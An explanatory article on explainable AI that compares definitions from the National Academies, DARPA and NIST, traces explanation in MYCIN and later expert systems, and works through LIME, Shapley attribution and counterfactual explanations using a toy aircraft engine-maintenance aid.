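# AI explanations: what they are, when they can be given, and what makes them satisfactory, accurate and efficient

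## What is an AI explanation?

An AI explanation is information about why an artificial intelligence (AI) system made a particular recommendation or took a particular action, given to a person who has to act on the result or is accountable for it. *Human-AI Teaming* (US National Academies, 2022) called explanation "a holy grail for AI systems", and researchers have sought it for almost as long as the field has existed. Early expert systems such as MYCIN, a medical program, worked from written rules and could answer "why?" by showing the rules they had applied. Most systems today learn from data and store what they learn as numerical weights, which people cannot read as reasons. Research on how to get explanations from such systems, and on how people use them, is called explainable AI, or XAI. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a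 report from the US standards institute NIST, cites the US Fair Credit Reporting Act and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation as laws that require information about the reasoning behind decisions.

Suppose an airline uses a program that has learned from years of engine records which patterns in sensor readings tend to come before a fault. The program recommends inspecting the left engine of one aircraft before its next flight, and two people want to know why. A planner has the afternoon to decide whether to take the aircraft out of tomorrow's schedule. The aircraft's pilot is a few minutes from landing and has just seen the recommendation on a cockpit display. The grounds for the recommendation are the same for both, but the planner has time to read a page about them, while the pilot can only glance at the display.

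### The National Academies definition

The committee defined an explanation as information about why the giver made a decision or took an action, generally provided afterwards and meant to help the questioner better understand how the giver reasons.

The *giver* is whoever or whatever made the decision, in this case the aid. The wording assumes that the explainer also made the decision, which may not be true of software. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) separates the explaining system from the explained one. In its running example, a smart-home app explains a coffee machine. Similarly, an airline could buy a second program to explain the aid.

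The *receiver* is the person who gets the explanation. The committee used "questioner" in its main text and "receiver" in a footnote, but "receiver" is the better word because some explanations are given before anyone asks a question. Leue and colleagues point out that someone can have a stake in the decision without being a receiver. For example, the passengers care a good deal whether the engine is sound, but nobody will explain the aid to them.

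The *rationale* is what led the giver to this decision. Suppose the aid recommended inspecting the left engine because its vibration had increased over twenty flights while the right engine's had not. "A bearing is wearing out" would explain the vibration rather than the aid's decision, though the planner may well want to hear it more. An explanation can be correct even when the decision was wrong. If the mechanics open the engine and find nothing, the vibration is still why the aid recommended the inspection.

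*Generally after* follows from the fact that a decision has to exist before anyone can report the reasons for it.

The purpose of an explanation is to improve a person's *mental model*, their working idea of how a system functions and what it will do next. A planner who learns that the aid reacts to slow drifts in vibration can guess what it will do with the next engine. The National Academies committee's definition requires only the intention to improve understanding, while other definitions require success. Among those that Leue and colleagues compare, Köhl and colleagues count information as an explanation only if it makes any representative of the target group understand the matter, whereas Chazette requires only that it contribute to the receiver's understanding. Leue and colleagues prefer Chazette's definition because a single piece of information seldom provides all the understanding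 needed. Under the committee's definition, an explanation that leaves the planner baffled is still an explanation, though a bad one. This definition seems more useful because it leaves room to ask how good any explanation is.

The committee attached two exceptions in footnotes, one of which covers explanations that nobody has asked for. If planners call every time to ask why the aid recommended something, its designers can have it attach its reasons to every recommendation. Such an *anticipatory explanation* still comes after the decision is made, but it can reach the planner with the recommendation or even before it. Between people, explaining oneself unprompted is partly a matter of manners. The committee cites Brown and Levinson's research on politeness for the point that it can signal differences of power, social distance and the size of the imposition.

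The other exception covers explanations that someone demands as a check. A teacher who asks a pupil to explain an answer wants to see whether the reasoning is sound, not to learn from the pupil. An investigator who asks why the aid cleared an engine that later failed is in much the same position. The committee gave this case one sentence, which is probably too little for AI, because regulators, accident investigators and the engineers who debug a system often ask for explanations in order to check. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2026) argues that forensic and compliance work has the strictest requirements for where the information in an explanation comes from.

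### Explainability, display transparency and interpretability

*Explainability* is a property of the system, not of any one explanation. The National Academies glossary defines it as the ability to provide satisfactory, accurate and efficient explanations of an AI system's results. The committee did not define the three adjectives. On an ordinary reading, a satisfactory explanation answers the receiver's question in terms the receiver can follow. An accurate explanation matches how the system actually reached its decision. An efficient explanation conveys what the receiver needs without taking much time or attention.

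The National Academies committee paired explainability with *display transparency*, which gives an operator a real-time understanding of what the system is doing. Two terms from the study of people at work help show why it wanted both. *Situation awareness* means perceiving what is going on, understanding what it means and projecting what comes next. The committee took these three levels from a 1988 definition by Mica Endsley, a human-factors engineer. The pilot has situation awareness if she sees the vibration reading, knows it is high for this phase of flight and can judge whether the engine will hold until touchdown. *Workload* means the mental resources a task demands relative to those the person has available. Flying the approach takes nearly all of the pilot's mental resources.

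Endsley (2019), in *Explainable and Transparent AI*, contrasted explainability with transparency. Explainability is often retrospective, focuses on why the system did something, and is separate from the system's actions and outputs. Transparency works in real time, covers whatever the operator needs for situation awareness, and belongs in the interface itself. She illustrated transparency with the Boeing 737 MAX 8, its MCAS flight-control software, and the "AOA disagree" alert, which warns pilots that the readings from the aircraft's angle-of-attack sensors do not match. The alert gives pilots information about the aircraft's state without giving reasons for any decision or action.

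For the pilot on approach, a transparent display might show that the aid is monitoring the left engine, the confidence level of its assessment, and the vibration level that will trigger an alarm. The committee believes that in fast, time-limited work, people use the display to make the immediate decision, while explanations mainly build mental models that improve situation awareness later. A pilot who reads the aid's explanation in the debriefing will better understand its warnings on the next approach.

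The distinction between transparency and explanation is less clear than this suggests. Endsley's own list of what an operator needs to understand includes the logic that led to a behaviour, so a reason shown live on the display seems to count as transparency. Verhagen (2026), in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, instead distinguishes the two by function. A system is transparent to the extent that it discloses information, and explainable to the extent that it clarifies what it has disclosed. By that test, "inspect left engine" is transparency and "because vibration has risen for twenty flights" is explanation, whether they appear on approach or a week later. Verhagen's distinction is easier to apply to a single sentence on a screen, but the committee's better reflects what matters to the pilot, which is whether she can use the information while she is flying.

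*Interpretability*, in the sense that concerns engineers most, is a property of the model, the learned part of the system that turns sensor readings into recommendations. A model is interpretable if a person can read it directly. Phillips and colleagues call such models self-interpretable and give the decision tree, a branching series of tests, as one example. If the aid were a small decision tree, a mechanic could trace the path from "vibration above the limit?" to "inspect", and the model would be its own explanation. A system can be explainable without having an interpretable model, as long as something produces good explanations for the model.

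Not everyone uses the words this way. For Verhagen, interpretability depends on what a particular user knows about the system, so the same model might be interpretable to the mechanic but not to the planner. In *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, a review of 100 articles, Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) note that researchers often use explainability, interpretability, understandability and transparency interchangeably. Leue and colleagues (2026) found no universally applicable definition, and they see this as an obstacle to standards and certification.

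### Two meanings of "post-hoc"

The phrase "post-hoc explanation" has two meanings, and writers do not always say which one they mean. In human-factors work, it means an explanation given after the decision. The National Academies committee uses "post-hoc" this way when it contrasts real-time information with later reviews. In machine learning, it means an explanation that a separate method produces for a finished model. *Towards an Explanation Space to Align Humans and Explainable-AI Teamwork* (2021) describes these methods as applied after training to a black-box model, one whose inner workings are hidden. Some of them work without access to the model's internals, by giving it chosen inputs and analyzing its outputs.

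An explanation can be post-hoc in either sense without being post-hoc in the other. If the aid is a decision tree and the planner reads its path through the branches the next morning, the explanation comes after the decision, but no separate method produced it. Now suppose the aid is a neural network, a model built from layers of numerical weights, and a second program probes the network and prints "main factor: vibration" beside the recommendation as it appears. A machine-learning researcher would call that explanation post-hoc, although the planner receives it with the recommendation.

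A third usage comes close to implying that the explanation is invented, which the first two meanings do not. Sheh and Monteath use "Post-Hoc Rationalisation" for explanations whose information comes from another system, or from an observer who watches the decisions from outside and knows no more than any other observer would. They contrast it with *introspective* explanation, where the information comes from the process that produced the decision and keeps its meaning along the way. They treat these as the ends of a scale based on the source of the information, not on timing.

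A rationale gives the considerations that produced a decision, while a rationalisation gives considerations that fit the decision but may have played no part in it. Suppose the left engine is also close to a scheduled overhaul. "It is nearly due anyway" would fit the recommendation and satisfy most planners, but it is a rationalisation if the aid never used the overhaul date. A log that the aid wrote as it worked can still give the rationale, even if the planner opens it a month later. Sheh and Monteath compare the problem to drawing curves through a point, because infinitely many explanations fit any one decision and only one of them matches the process that led to it. They add that the receiver may be unable to tell which kind she is reading.

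A more introspective explanation is not always better. A printout of the computer's memory at every step of the calculation is as introspective as an explanation can get, but it is useless to a reader for anything but a trivial problem. Sheh and Monteath also think that some receivers don't need the true reason. If a service robot surprises its user, Sheh and Monteath would accept an explanation that the user is likely to understand and believe over a true one, provided it fits the behaviour the user is likely to see. For accident investigation and legal compliance, they want the true reason. By the National Academies criteria, the robot's plausible but untrue explanation would fail on accuracy even if it satisfied the user.

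### DARPA's definition and NIST's four principles

Two US government bodies had already defined explainable AI. One was DARPA, the research agency of the Department of Defense, which planned its XAI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to a retrospective by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021). *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) gives the agency's definition of explainable systems as those that can explain their rationale to a human user, describe their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in the future.

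DARPA's definition and the National Academies' both include the rationale, but DARPA's also covers more. Gunning and Aha list six questions that a user might ask a system. "Why did you do that?" and "Why not something else?" concern a decision. The other four are about when the system succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it and how to correct an error. An aid that met DARPA's definition would let the planner know, for instance, that it is reliable on vibration faults and poor at detecting cracked blades. The National Academies committee also wanted people to have this kind of information, but treated it as part of transparency, together with predictability.

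DARPA's definition doesn't specify when the explanation should come or how much of the user's time it should take. It also covers a narrower audience, end users who depend on the system's output, such as an intelligence analyst deciding which of a program's leads to pursue. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, DARPA's page on the programme, gives the aim as making models more explainable while keeping their predictions highly accurate. Neither the National Academies nor NIST included this demand for accurate predictions in their definitions.

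Phillips and colleagues at NIST set out four principles:

- *Explanation*: the system delivers or contains evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- *Meaningful*: the intended receivers can understand the explanations.
- *Explanation accuracy*: an explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output or the system's process.
- *Knowledge limits*: the system operates only under the conditions for which its makers designed it, and only when it reaches sufficient confidence in its output.

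Phillips and colleagues deliberately define explanation broadly. "Process" includes documentation and the data behind a system, so a sheet describing how the airline trained the aid would qualify, even though it isn't about any particular decision. They also treat the US weather service's message "Tornado Warning: Take Action!" as both an alert and a simple explanation. A warning light for the left engine, the cockpit equivalent, would be display transparency in the National Academies scheme. The explanation principle sets no standard of quality, so wrong or unreadable reasons satisfy it. The principles on meaning and accuracy exist to rule those out.

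NIST's knowledge-limits principle has no counterpart in the National Academies definition of explainability, and it requires more than DARPA's definition, which has the user learn the system's strengths and weaknesses and decide what to do about them. NIST's principle requires the system itself to stop when it reaches its limits. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a bird classifier that receives a picture of an apple and answers that it can find no bird. Similarly, the maintenance aid should withhold its recommendation when it receives readings from a type of engine that was not in its training data. The principle may not belong under explainability, since it governs when a system may answer rather than how it explains the answer, but a refusal that includes a reason does tell the receiver something about how the system works.

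NIST's meaningful and accuracy principles match "satisfactory" and "accurate" in the National Academies list fairly well. Efficiency has no counterpart in NIST's principles or DARPA's definition. Phillips and colleagues recommend brevity for the tornado warning, so that a wide audience understands it and acts quickly, but they treat brevity as one way of being meaningful. The National Academies committee had military operations in mind, where the receiver is often busy with something else, and it made the effort of taking in an explanation a separate criterion.

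## What should an explanation of a decision contain?

The National Academies definition requires an explanation to include the rationale behind a decision, but it doesn't specify how much of the rationale to give or in what terms. The people who built expert systems in the 1970s had to decide both. At first, they had the programs print their reasoning one rule at a time.

### MYCIN's chain of rules

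MYCIN, a Stanford program, advised doctors on infectious diseases. Most of its if-then rules included a number for the strength of the evidence. To identify an organism, it picked a rule whose conclusion could name one and checked the rule's conditions. When it lacked the information to check a condition, it looked for other rules that could supply it, or requested it from the doctor.

*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) prints part of a session in which MYCIN asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY instead of answering, and MYCIN displays the rule it is trying to apply. MYCIN has already established that the organism is gram-negative (a result from a standard stain), rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, the rule gives strong evidence (0.8) that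 the organism belongs to the bacterial family Enterobacteriaceae. A second WHY displays the rule one level higher, which uses the family to identify the organism. The command HOW goes in the other direction. It gives the number of the rule that established the oxygen condition, and for the stain it gives "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor answered.

MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands both used a tree of goals that the program built during the consultation, along with the rules it had tried for each goal. WHY moved up this tree and HOW moved down it. The tree also included rules that had failed, so a doctor could ask why MYCIN had ruled out streptococcus and learn what had stopped the relevant rules from applying.

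Suppose the maintenance aid worked this way and asked the planner whether mechanics had recently changed the left engine's vibration sensor. If she typed WHY, she would see a rule: vibration has risen on the left engine but not on the right, so if the sensor is the old one, there is strong evidence of a fault in the engine. Typing HOW would show her the readings from the last twenty flights.

These commands grew out of a debugging tool. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the MYCIN team's history of its work, Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The team realised that an English translation would help doctors, and Randall Davis expanded the command into WHY and HOW. The team later surveyed 200 physicians, who ranked good explanations as the most important requirement for such a program. The survey did not show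 whether a printed rule met that requirement. Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, think that raw traces are best suited to debugging.

### What the trace left out

When William Clancey tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules, he found that the rules explained little. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) gives the example of a rule against prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic, to children under eight. The rule exists because the drug settles in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth. MYCIN could follow the rule without that information, so nobody had put it in, and the WHY command could only display the rule. A doctor needs to know the reason to weigh stained teeth against an infection that no other drug will cure.

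The rules also hid MYCIN's strategy. MYCIN established that a patient had meningitis before considering whether it was bacterial, which is a sensible way to narrow down a diagnosis, but this plan existed only as the order of the conditions inside a rule. The order of the rules themselves reflected no strategy, because MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which depended on when someone had entered them. If a student asked why one question came before another, there might have been no diagnostic reason.

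William Swartout found similar gaps in a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. In 1979 he had medical students and fellows use the program and ask questions aloud, which he tried to answer himself. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) describes their questions. One user asked how the program had calculated its target for the amount of drug in the body, and the program's trace could show this. Another asked why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose, and Swartout had to explain that the patient would soon have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug. A third didn't understand whether "stable" kidney function also had to be normal. The trials were informal and weren't formally analysed, so they show that such questions come up but not how often.

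Swartout pointed out that a person can bake a cake without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder. Similarly, the digitalis program could work without the knowledge its programmers had used to write it. Its trace was also cluttered with record keeping. For the check of a patient's thyroid function, the trace listed several such steps, including adding the condition to a list of "reasons of reduction", but contained no direct statement that the dose would go down.

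### Strategy, justification and reconstruction

Clancey's solution was to write the strategy down. Clancey and Letsinger's *NEOMYCIN* describes a reorganised version of MYCIN that separates its method of diagnosis from its medical knowledge. The method consists of tasks, such as testing a hypothesis, and *metarules* for carrying them out. Hasling, Clancey and Rennels (1983), in *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System*, count 30 tasks and 74 metarules, none of which mentions medicine. If NEOMYCIN asks whether a patient has a fever and the doctor types WHY, it explains that it is trying to decide whether the patient has an infection, and that fever is strongly associated with infection. The doctor can also ask for an abstract version, which gives the general principle without the patient's details. In trials, however, people needed to understand the medical concepts before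 they could appreciate explanations of strategy.

Swartout built a system called XPLAIN to provide the missing justifications. XPLAIN wrote the digitalis program itself and kept a record of how it did so. It started from facts about the drug and the heart, and principles for acting on them, and refined an abstract goal step by step into working code. The record connected each step of the finished program to the facts and principles behind it. An explanation could then include the effect of calcium on the heart, as well as "the dose is lower because calcium is high". Swartout reports in *XPLAIN* (1983) that the system rebuilt major portions of the digitalis program and gave "superior explanations", though this is his own assessment.

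For the engine, a trace would show the planner that vibration has risen only on the left side, so the aid recommends an inspection. A strategic explanation would add that the aid compares the two engines first because a rise in both would point to something they share. A justification would add that a worn bearing lets the shaft move, and that the movement grows as the bearing wears. The justification is more useful to the planner than the strategy because it helps her judge whether this rise looks like wear.

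Strictly, though, a justification may not be part of the system's rationale. MYCIN did not use tooth staining in its reasoning. The staining was a person's reason for writing the rule, and it may not have been even that, because Clancey found that physicians often couldn't explain why the rules they followed were correct.

XPLAIN also depended on somebody already knowing the justification. The maintenance aid learned its patterns from engine records, and some of those patterns may have no known mechanism. In Clancey's classification of rules, such a pattern is an *empirical association*, a correlation whose process nobody understands. The best justification available for it is its track record, meaning how many earlier engines with the same drift turned out to have a fault.

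In *Reconstructive Expert System Explanation* (1992), Michael Wick and William Thompson argued that a trace suits the engineers who maintain a system, but that users often need an account that reorganises the reasoning and brings in further knowledge. They therefore stopped basing users' explanations on the trace and treated producing an explanation as a second problem for the computer to solve. The aid might have worked through hundreds of readings and eliminated faults one by one, but the planner's account could open with the suspected bearing and then give the evidence for it. This account would be much easier to read, but it would lose the trace's direct link to what the program did, so it might not be true to the system.

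### Contrast, selection and conversation

The computer scientist Tim Miller thought that AI researchers had been relying on their own idea of a good explanation and should look at how people explain things to each other. His 2019 review of the philosophy and psychology of explanation, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, found that people ask why one thing happened instead of another, expect a few causes rather than all of them, and explain things in conversation.

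The philosopher Bas van Fraassen had already built a theory on the first point. As Rosenfeld and Richardson summarise it, an explanation always answers a question, stated or implied, about why one possibility was chosen over others. "Why inspect the left engine?" could be any of these:

- Why the left engine and not the right? Only the left engine's vibration has risen.
- Why tomorrow and not at next month's overhaul? At the present rate, the vibration will pass its limit in ten days.
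- Why an inspection and not a new sensor? A second sensor shows the same rise.

Each answer uses a different part of the rationale and leaves out anything the two alternatives have in common. For example, if both engines are the same age, age can't explain why the aid picked the left one.

People often leave the alternative unstated, which makes it hard for a program to tell which question to answer. The MYCIN team found simple questions that could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user knew and what had come up earlier. MYCIN partly addressed this by restating each WHY in full before answering it, so that the doctor could see how it had interpreted the question. Van Fraassen's theory also doesn't seem to cover everything people ask. The digitalis user, for example, wanted to know what the word "stable" meant.

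*Explainable Artificial Intelligence: What Were You Thinking?* (Miller, 2019) argues that a reason with more than five to seven variables is too much for working memory, while current models combine thousands or millions. Clancey had noticed that causal detail also has no natural end, since explaining the tetracycline rule soon leads to the theory of chemical bonds. He thought people are satisfied once an explanation reaches something familiar. Most will stop at the stained teeth, and nobody asks why those are undesirable. The planner will probably be satisfied to hear that a bearing is worn, while the mechanic will want to know which one.

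Clancey tested the idea with a small program that restated MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in a familiar story in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site of infection, multiplies and causes symptoms. For the rule that links alcoholism to one kind of meningitis, the program explained that alcoholism lets organisms pass from the mouth and throat to the lungs and makes the patient more susceptible. It left the reader to fill in the remaining steps.

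MYCIN was also weak on the third point, conversation. It could not handle dialogue, so the doctor had to spell out every question in full. The National Academies committee observed that when people explain things to each other, both parties work towards an explanation that satisfies them. The planner might ask why the aid picked the left engine, then whether the sensor could be wrong, and then whether the inspection could wait until Thursday. The first answer can be short because she can ask follow-up questions.

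### Soliloquies and the receiver's beliefs

Tathagata Chakraborti and colleagues complained in 2017 that AI explanations were soliloquies, long speeches that go through the system's whole reasoning without regard to the listener. The National Academies committee repeated the complaint, saying that such explanations at best give people more than they want to know and at worst rely on ways of reasoning that people don't understand. MYCIN's explanations fit this description only partly, since WHY produced one rule at a time and the doctor decided whether to go on. The digitalis trace fits it better because it includes the program's record keeping.

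A full account of a system's reasoning can fail as an explanation even if the listener has time for all of it. Suppose the planner knows that mechanics fitted a new vibration sensor last week, and she assumes that the sensor is causing the high readings. A full account of the aid's calculations would show her twenty flights of data that she already distrusts. She needs one sentence telling her that the readings began to rise two weeks before the sensor was fitted. Chakraborti and colleagues proposed a method called model reconciliation, which looks for differences between the system's model of the situation and the person's, and explains those differences.

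The committee concluded from this that an effective explanation has to fit the receiver's needs, beliefs and interests, a general rule it traced back to Aristotle's *Rhetoric*. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) had already tried to automate part of this with a prototype that rated the complexity and importance of its concepts and used the ratings to suit an explanation to the user's expertise. The committee noted that systems may need a model of the receiver to tailor explanations, and that the back-and-forth would require better natural language than AI systems had in 2022. Language models have since supplied much of that fluency, but they can still be wrong about what the planner believes.

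An explanation can fit someone's beliefs without agreeing with them. The sentence about the sensor works because it corrects a mistake. An explanation can also fit what people believe and be false. In another of Clancey's examples, medical students long learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis because bacteria eat glucose. Biologists have discredited that explanation, but it is still a good way to remember the rule.

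### Complete or selected?

The disagreement comes partly from the word "complete". A complete account of why the engine is vibrating would never end, for the reason Clancey gave. A log could hold a complete account of what the aid did, but it would be no more useful to the planner than a printout of the computer's memory. An explanation she can use will therefore leave most of it out.

Selected explanations are plausibly easier to understand than complete ones, but the evidence here is fairly thin. It consists of the limits of working memory and Swartout's judgement that record-keeping steps were more likely to confuse a physician than to enlighten one. It includes no direct comparison of people given complete explanations with people given selected ones.

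An explanation can reassure someone without giving the real reason for a decision. Miller imagines a customer who buys a book in a shop, then finds an online retailer recommending the same book and suspects that his credit card company has sold his data. Through a link on the page, the retailer explains that he recently viewed a related book and that other customers bought both. This reassures him, but Miller admits that the real reason could be that the retailer has too many copies and wants to sell them.

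Something similar could happen with the engine, even if every word of the explanation is true. Suppose the aid also recommends inspections earlier when a hangar is free, and on vibration alone would have recommended this one for next week instead of tomorrow. The planner asks why it picked the left engine and not the right, and learns that only the left engine's vibration has risen. That answer is correct, and it properly leaves out the hangar, which is available for either engine. But she now thinks the fault is more urgent than it is, so she may cancel a flight. She would have learned about the hangar only if she had asked why the inspection should be tomorrow and not next week.

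Selection can also reveal a hidden cause. In another of Miller's invented cases, recruiters check a CV-screening tool for bias by listing the ten items that counted most for and against each applicant. When "gymnastics" counts against a man, they dismiss it as an anomaly. Then it counts against a woman too, as does her presidency of a Women in Tech society. The recruiters ask what would have had to change for her to be shortlisted. The answer is a fictitious CV that lists chess instead of gymnastics and omits her volunteer work. Miller based the case on a real tool at Amazon that had learned to reject women's CVs. The contrast made the bias obvious, but the recruiters might never have investigated further if their lists had included only the top three items.

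A reasonable rule would be to leave out a cause only if knowing about it wouldn't change what the receiver does. Under this rule, the explanation can omit how the aid smooths its readings but has to mention the hangar. The rule is hard to apply, partly because the designer of the explanation has to guess what the planner would do, and partly because the designer may want her to do something in particular. The MYCIN team listed acceptance and persuasion among the purposes of explanation, alongside understanding, debugging and education. A designer who mainly wants planners to accept the aid's advice has a reason to mention the vibration and omit the hangar.

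Keeping the full record behind the short account gives some protection when the short account leaves something out. The National Academies committee wanted techniques that let a receiver quickly find the part of the reasoning that matters to her, and MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands were an early version of this. An accident investigator needs the whole record because she can't know in advance which cause will matter. But a planner who accepts the vibration as the explanation has no reason to open the record, so the short account has to mention the hangar.

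## How is an explanation worked out after a decision?

MYCIN could display its rules because people had written them. The maintenance aid learned its patterns from engine records and has no rules to display, so somebody has to infer its reasons from its behavior. The usual approach is to change the inputs, run the model again and compare the results. LIME, Shapley attribution and counterfactual search all do this. They are post-hoc in the machine-learning sense because a separate program explains the finished model. Model reconciliation, which suits planning programs, instead compares the program's assumptions with the user's.

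A toy version of the aid makes these methods easier to compare. Suppose it takes three inputs, vibration (v), temperature (t) and hours since the last overhaul (h), each of which is 1 if high and 0 if normal. It calculates

score = 0.1 + 0.3v + 0.1t + 0.2vt

and recommends an inspection if the score is 0.5 or more. Hours don't appear in the formula, so they have no effect. The last term adds 0.2 only when vibration and temperature are both high. The left engine is high on all three inputs.

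| Vibration | Temperature | Score | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | 0.7 | inspect |
| high | normal | 0.4 | don't inspect |
| normal | high | 0.2 | don't inspect |
| normal | normal | 0.1 | don't inspect |

This formula is short enough to explain without a special method. The methods would treat it as a black box, but we can check their results because we know the formula.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It builds a *surrogate*, a simple model that imitates a complex one and that people can read in its place. A complex model may follow no simple rule overall, but its behaviour around a single case is often close to a straight line. LIME finds that line as follows:

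1. Describe the case as a list of parts that can be present or absent, such as the words of a text or the patches of an image.
2. Make variants of the case by removing parts at random.
3. Run the model on each variant and record its output.
4. Give each variant a weight according to how close it is to the original.
5. Fit a linear model to the outputs, using only a few of the parts.

In symbols, LIME chooses the surrogate g that minimises

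Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

Here f is the original model, z is a variant and π(z) is its closeness to the original case. The sum is the surrogate's squared error, with more weight on close variants. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues set a strict limit on the number of words a surrogate could use by making the penalty infinite above that limit.

The toy aid has only eight possible variants, so LIME can try them all. Suppose a variant's weight is divided by four for each input changed from high to normal. The best surrogate is then −0.028 + 0.46v + 0.26t, which gives the left engine 0.692, close to the true 0.7. The planner would see "vibration 0.46, temperature 0.26, hours 0".

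Those numbers depend on how the variants are weighted. If all eight variants counted equally, the numbers would be 0.4 for vibration and 0.2 for temperature. If variants with more than one change counted for almost nothing, the numbers would approach 0.5 and 0.3. With larger models, the numbers also depend on chance, because LIME can only try a sample of the variants. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns against overlooking the uncertainty in the fitting. The explanation also depends on the limit on complexity. If a designer allowed only one input, the explanation would mention vibration but not temperature.

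LIME can still expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a program that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The program was right on 94% of the posts held back from training, but for one post the explanation listed the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The program had learned a pattern in its data that would not hold elsewhere.

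LIME can only explain a decision in terms of the parts of the input that its designer chose. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Removing patches from a photograph won't reveal that the label depends on the tint.

### Shapley attribution

LIME's output is a *feature attribution*, a list of the inputs with a number for how much each contributed. These numbers can also be calculated with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among the players who earned it together. In an explanation, the players are the inputs, and the payoff is the difference between the model's score for the case being explained and its score for a reference case, called the *baseline*.

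We start with a baseline engine that has three normal readings and a score of 0.1, then change the readings to the left engine's values one at a time. If vibration changes first, it adds 0.3, and temperature then adds another 0.3. If temperature changes first, it adds only 0.1, and vibration then adds 0.5. The order matters because whichever of the two changes second also adds the 0.2 for the combination. A reading's Shapley value is the average amount it adds over all possible orders, which is 0.4 for vibration, 0.2 for temperature and 0 for hours. These add up to 0.6, the difference between the left engine's score of 0.7 and the baseline's 0.1.

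For an input i among n inputs, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] · [f(S and i) − f(S)]

The sum covers every set S of inputs that leaves out i, and s is the number of inputs in S. f(S) is the score when the inputs in S have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, combined this idea with LIME under the name SHAP. They showed that LIME and five other methods produce explanations of the same form, a starting value plus a number for each input. They proved that, within this form, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The numbers must add up to the model's output, and an absent input must get zero. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination,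 its number must not fall. LIME's surrogate for the left engine breaks the first condition because it gives 0.692 instead of 0.7. Lundberg and Lee also found a set of weights that makes LIME's procedure return Shapley values.

The proof doesn't determine which baseline to use. Suppose the right engine is as hot as the left but has normal vibration, so its score is 0.2. With the right engine as the baseline, vibration gets 0.5 and temperature gets 0. This attribution explains why the left engine's score differs from the right engine's, while the earlier one explained why it differs from a healthy engine's. A planner who sees the numbers without the baseline can't tell which difference they explain.

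SHAP, as Lundberg and Lee define it, uses an average case as the baseline and fills in missing inputs based on the known ones. This can give credit to an input the model doesn't use. Suppose half the airline's engines are high on all three inputs and half are normal on all three. The average score is 0.4. Any one reading is enough to work out the other two, so the inputs share the remaining 0.3 equally. Hours gets 0.1, although the aid never uses it. Several practical shortcuts avoid this by assuming the inputs are independent. Hours then gets 0, but the method has to score combinations of readings no engine in the fleet has had.

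### The nearest counterfactual

A *counterfactual* states what would have had to differ for the decision to be different. The toy aid has two that change a single input:

- If vibration had been normal, the score would have been 0.2 and the aid would not have recommended an inspection.
- If temperature had been normal, the score would have been 0.4, with the same result.

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) proposed such statements for people affected by automated decisions. It argues that surrogates like LIME's have to trade off how well they fit, how simple they are and how large a region they cover, and that nobody had studied how to convey these limits to lay readers. A counterfactual is easier for the reader, who doesn't have to understand how the model works.

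With three yes-or-no inputs, a program can find the counterfactuals by trying every combination. For larger models, the paper leaves the model as it is and searches for a new input x′ that minimises

λ · [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

The first part measures how far the model's output is from the desired output y′, and the second part, d, how far x′ is from the original input x. The search raises λ until the output is close enough to the target. It also starts from several random points, because they may lead to different counterfactuals that are all worth showing.

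The distance d adds up the changes to the inputs, after dividing each change by how much that input typically varies. This distance tends to produce counterfactuals that change only a few inputs, and the division can change which counterfactual is nearest. Suppose the left engine's vibration is 6 units above the normal range and typically varies by 2, while its temperature is 8 degrees above the range and typically varies by 8. Bringing vibration back to normal is a distance of 3, and bringing temperature back is a distance of 1. The nearest counterfactual would then change temperature, which has only half of vibration's Shapley value.

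A counterfactual doesn't show that the inputs it leaves out were irrelevant. The same paper describes a small neural network trained to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. Some of the counterfactuals for black students changed their race, which is evidence that the network's predictions for them depended on it. The counterfactuals for white students didn't change their race, but that isn't evidence that their predictions were unaffected by it. Similarly, "if vibration had been normal" is true of the left engine but doesn't show whether temperature mattered. The paper recommends giving several different counterfactuals.

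The nearest change may also be one that could never happen. For image models, it is often a set of pixel changes that a person can barely see and no real photograph would contain. In the engine example, a worn bearing might raise both vibration and temperature, so a very hot engine with normal vibration would be rare. A counterfactual also describes the aid rather than the engine. Disconnecting the vibration sensor might reverse the recommendation, but the bearing would still be worn.

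### Why the attribution and the counterfactuals differ

The Shapley values give vibration twice as much credit as temperature, yet a normal reading on either would have reversed the advice. Both results are correct, because the Shapley values divide up the 0.6 by which the left engine's score exceeds a healthy engine's, while the counterfactuals show which changes would bring the score below 0.5.

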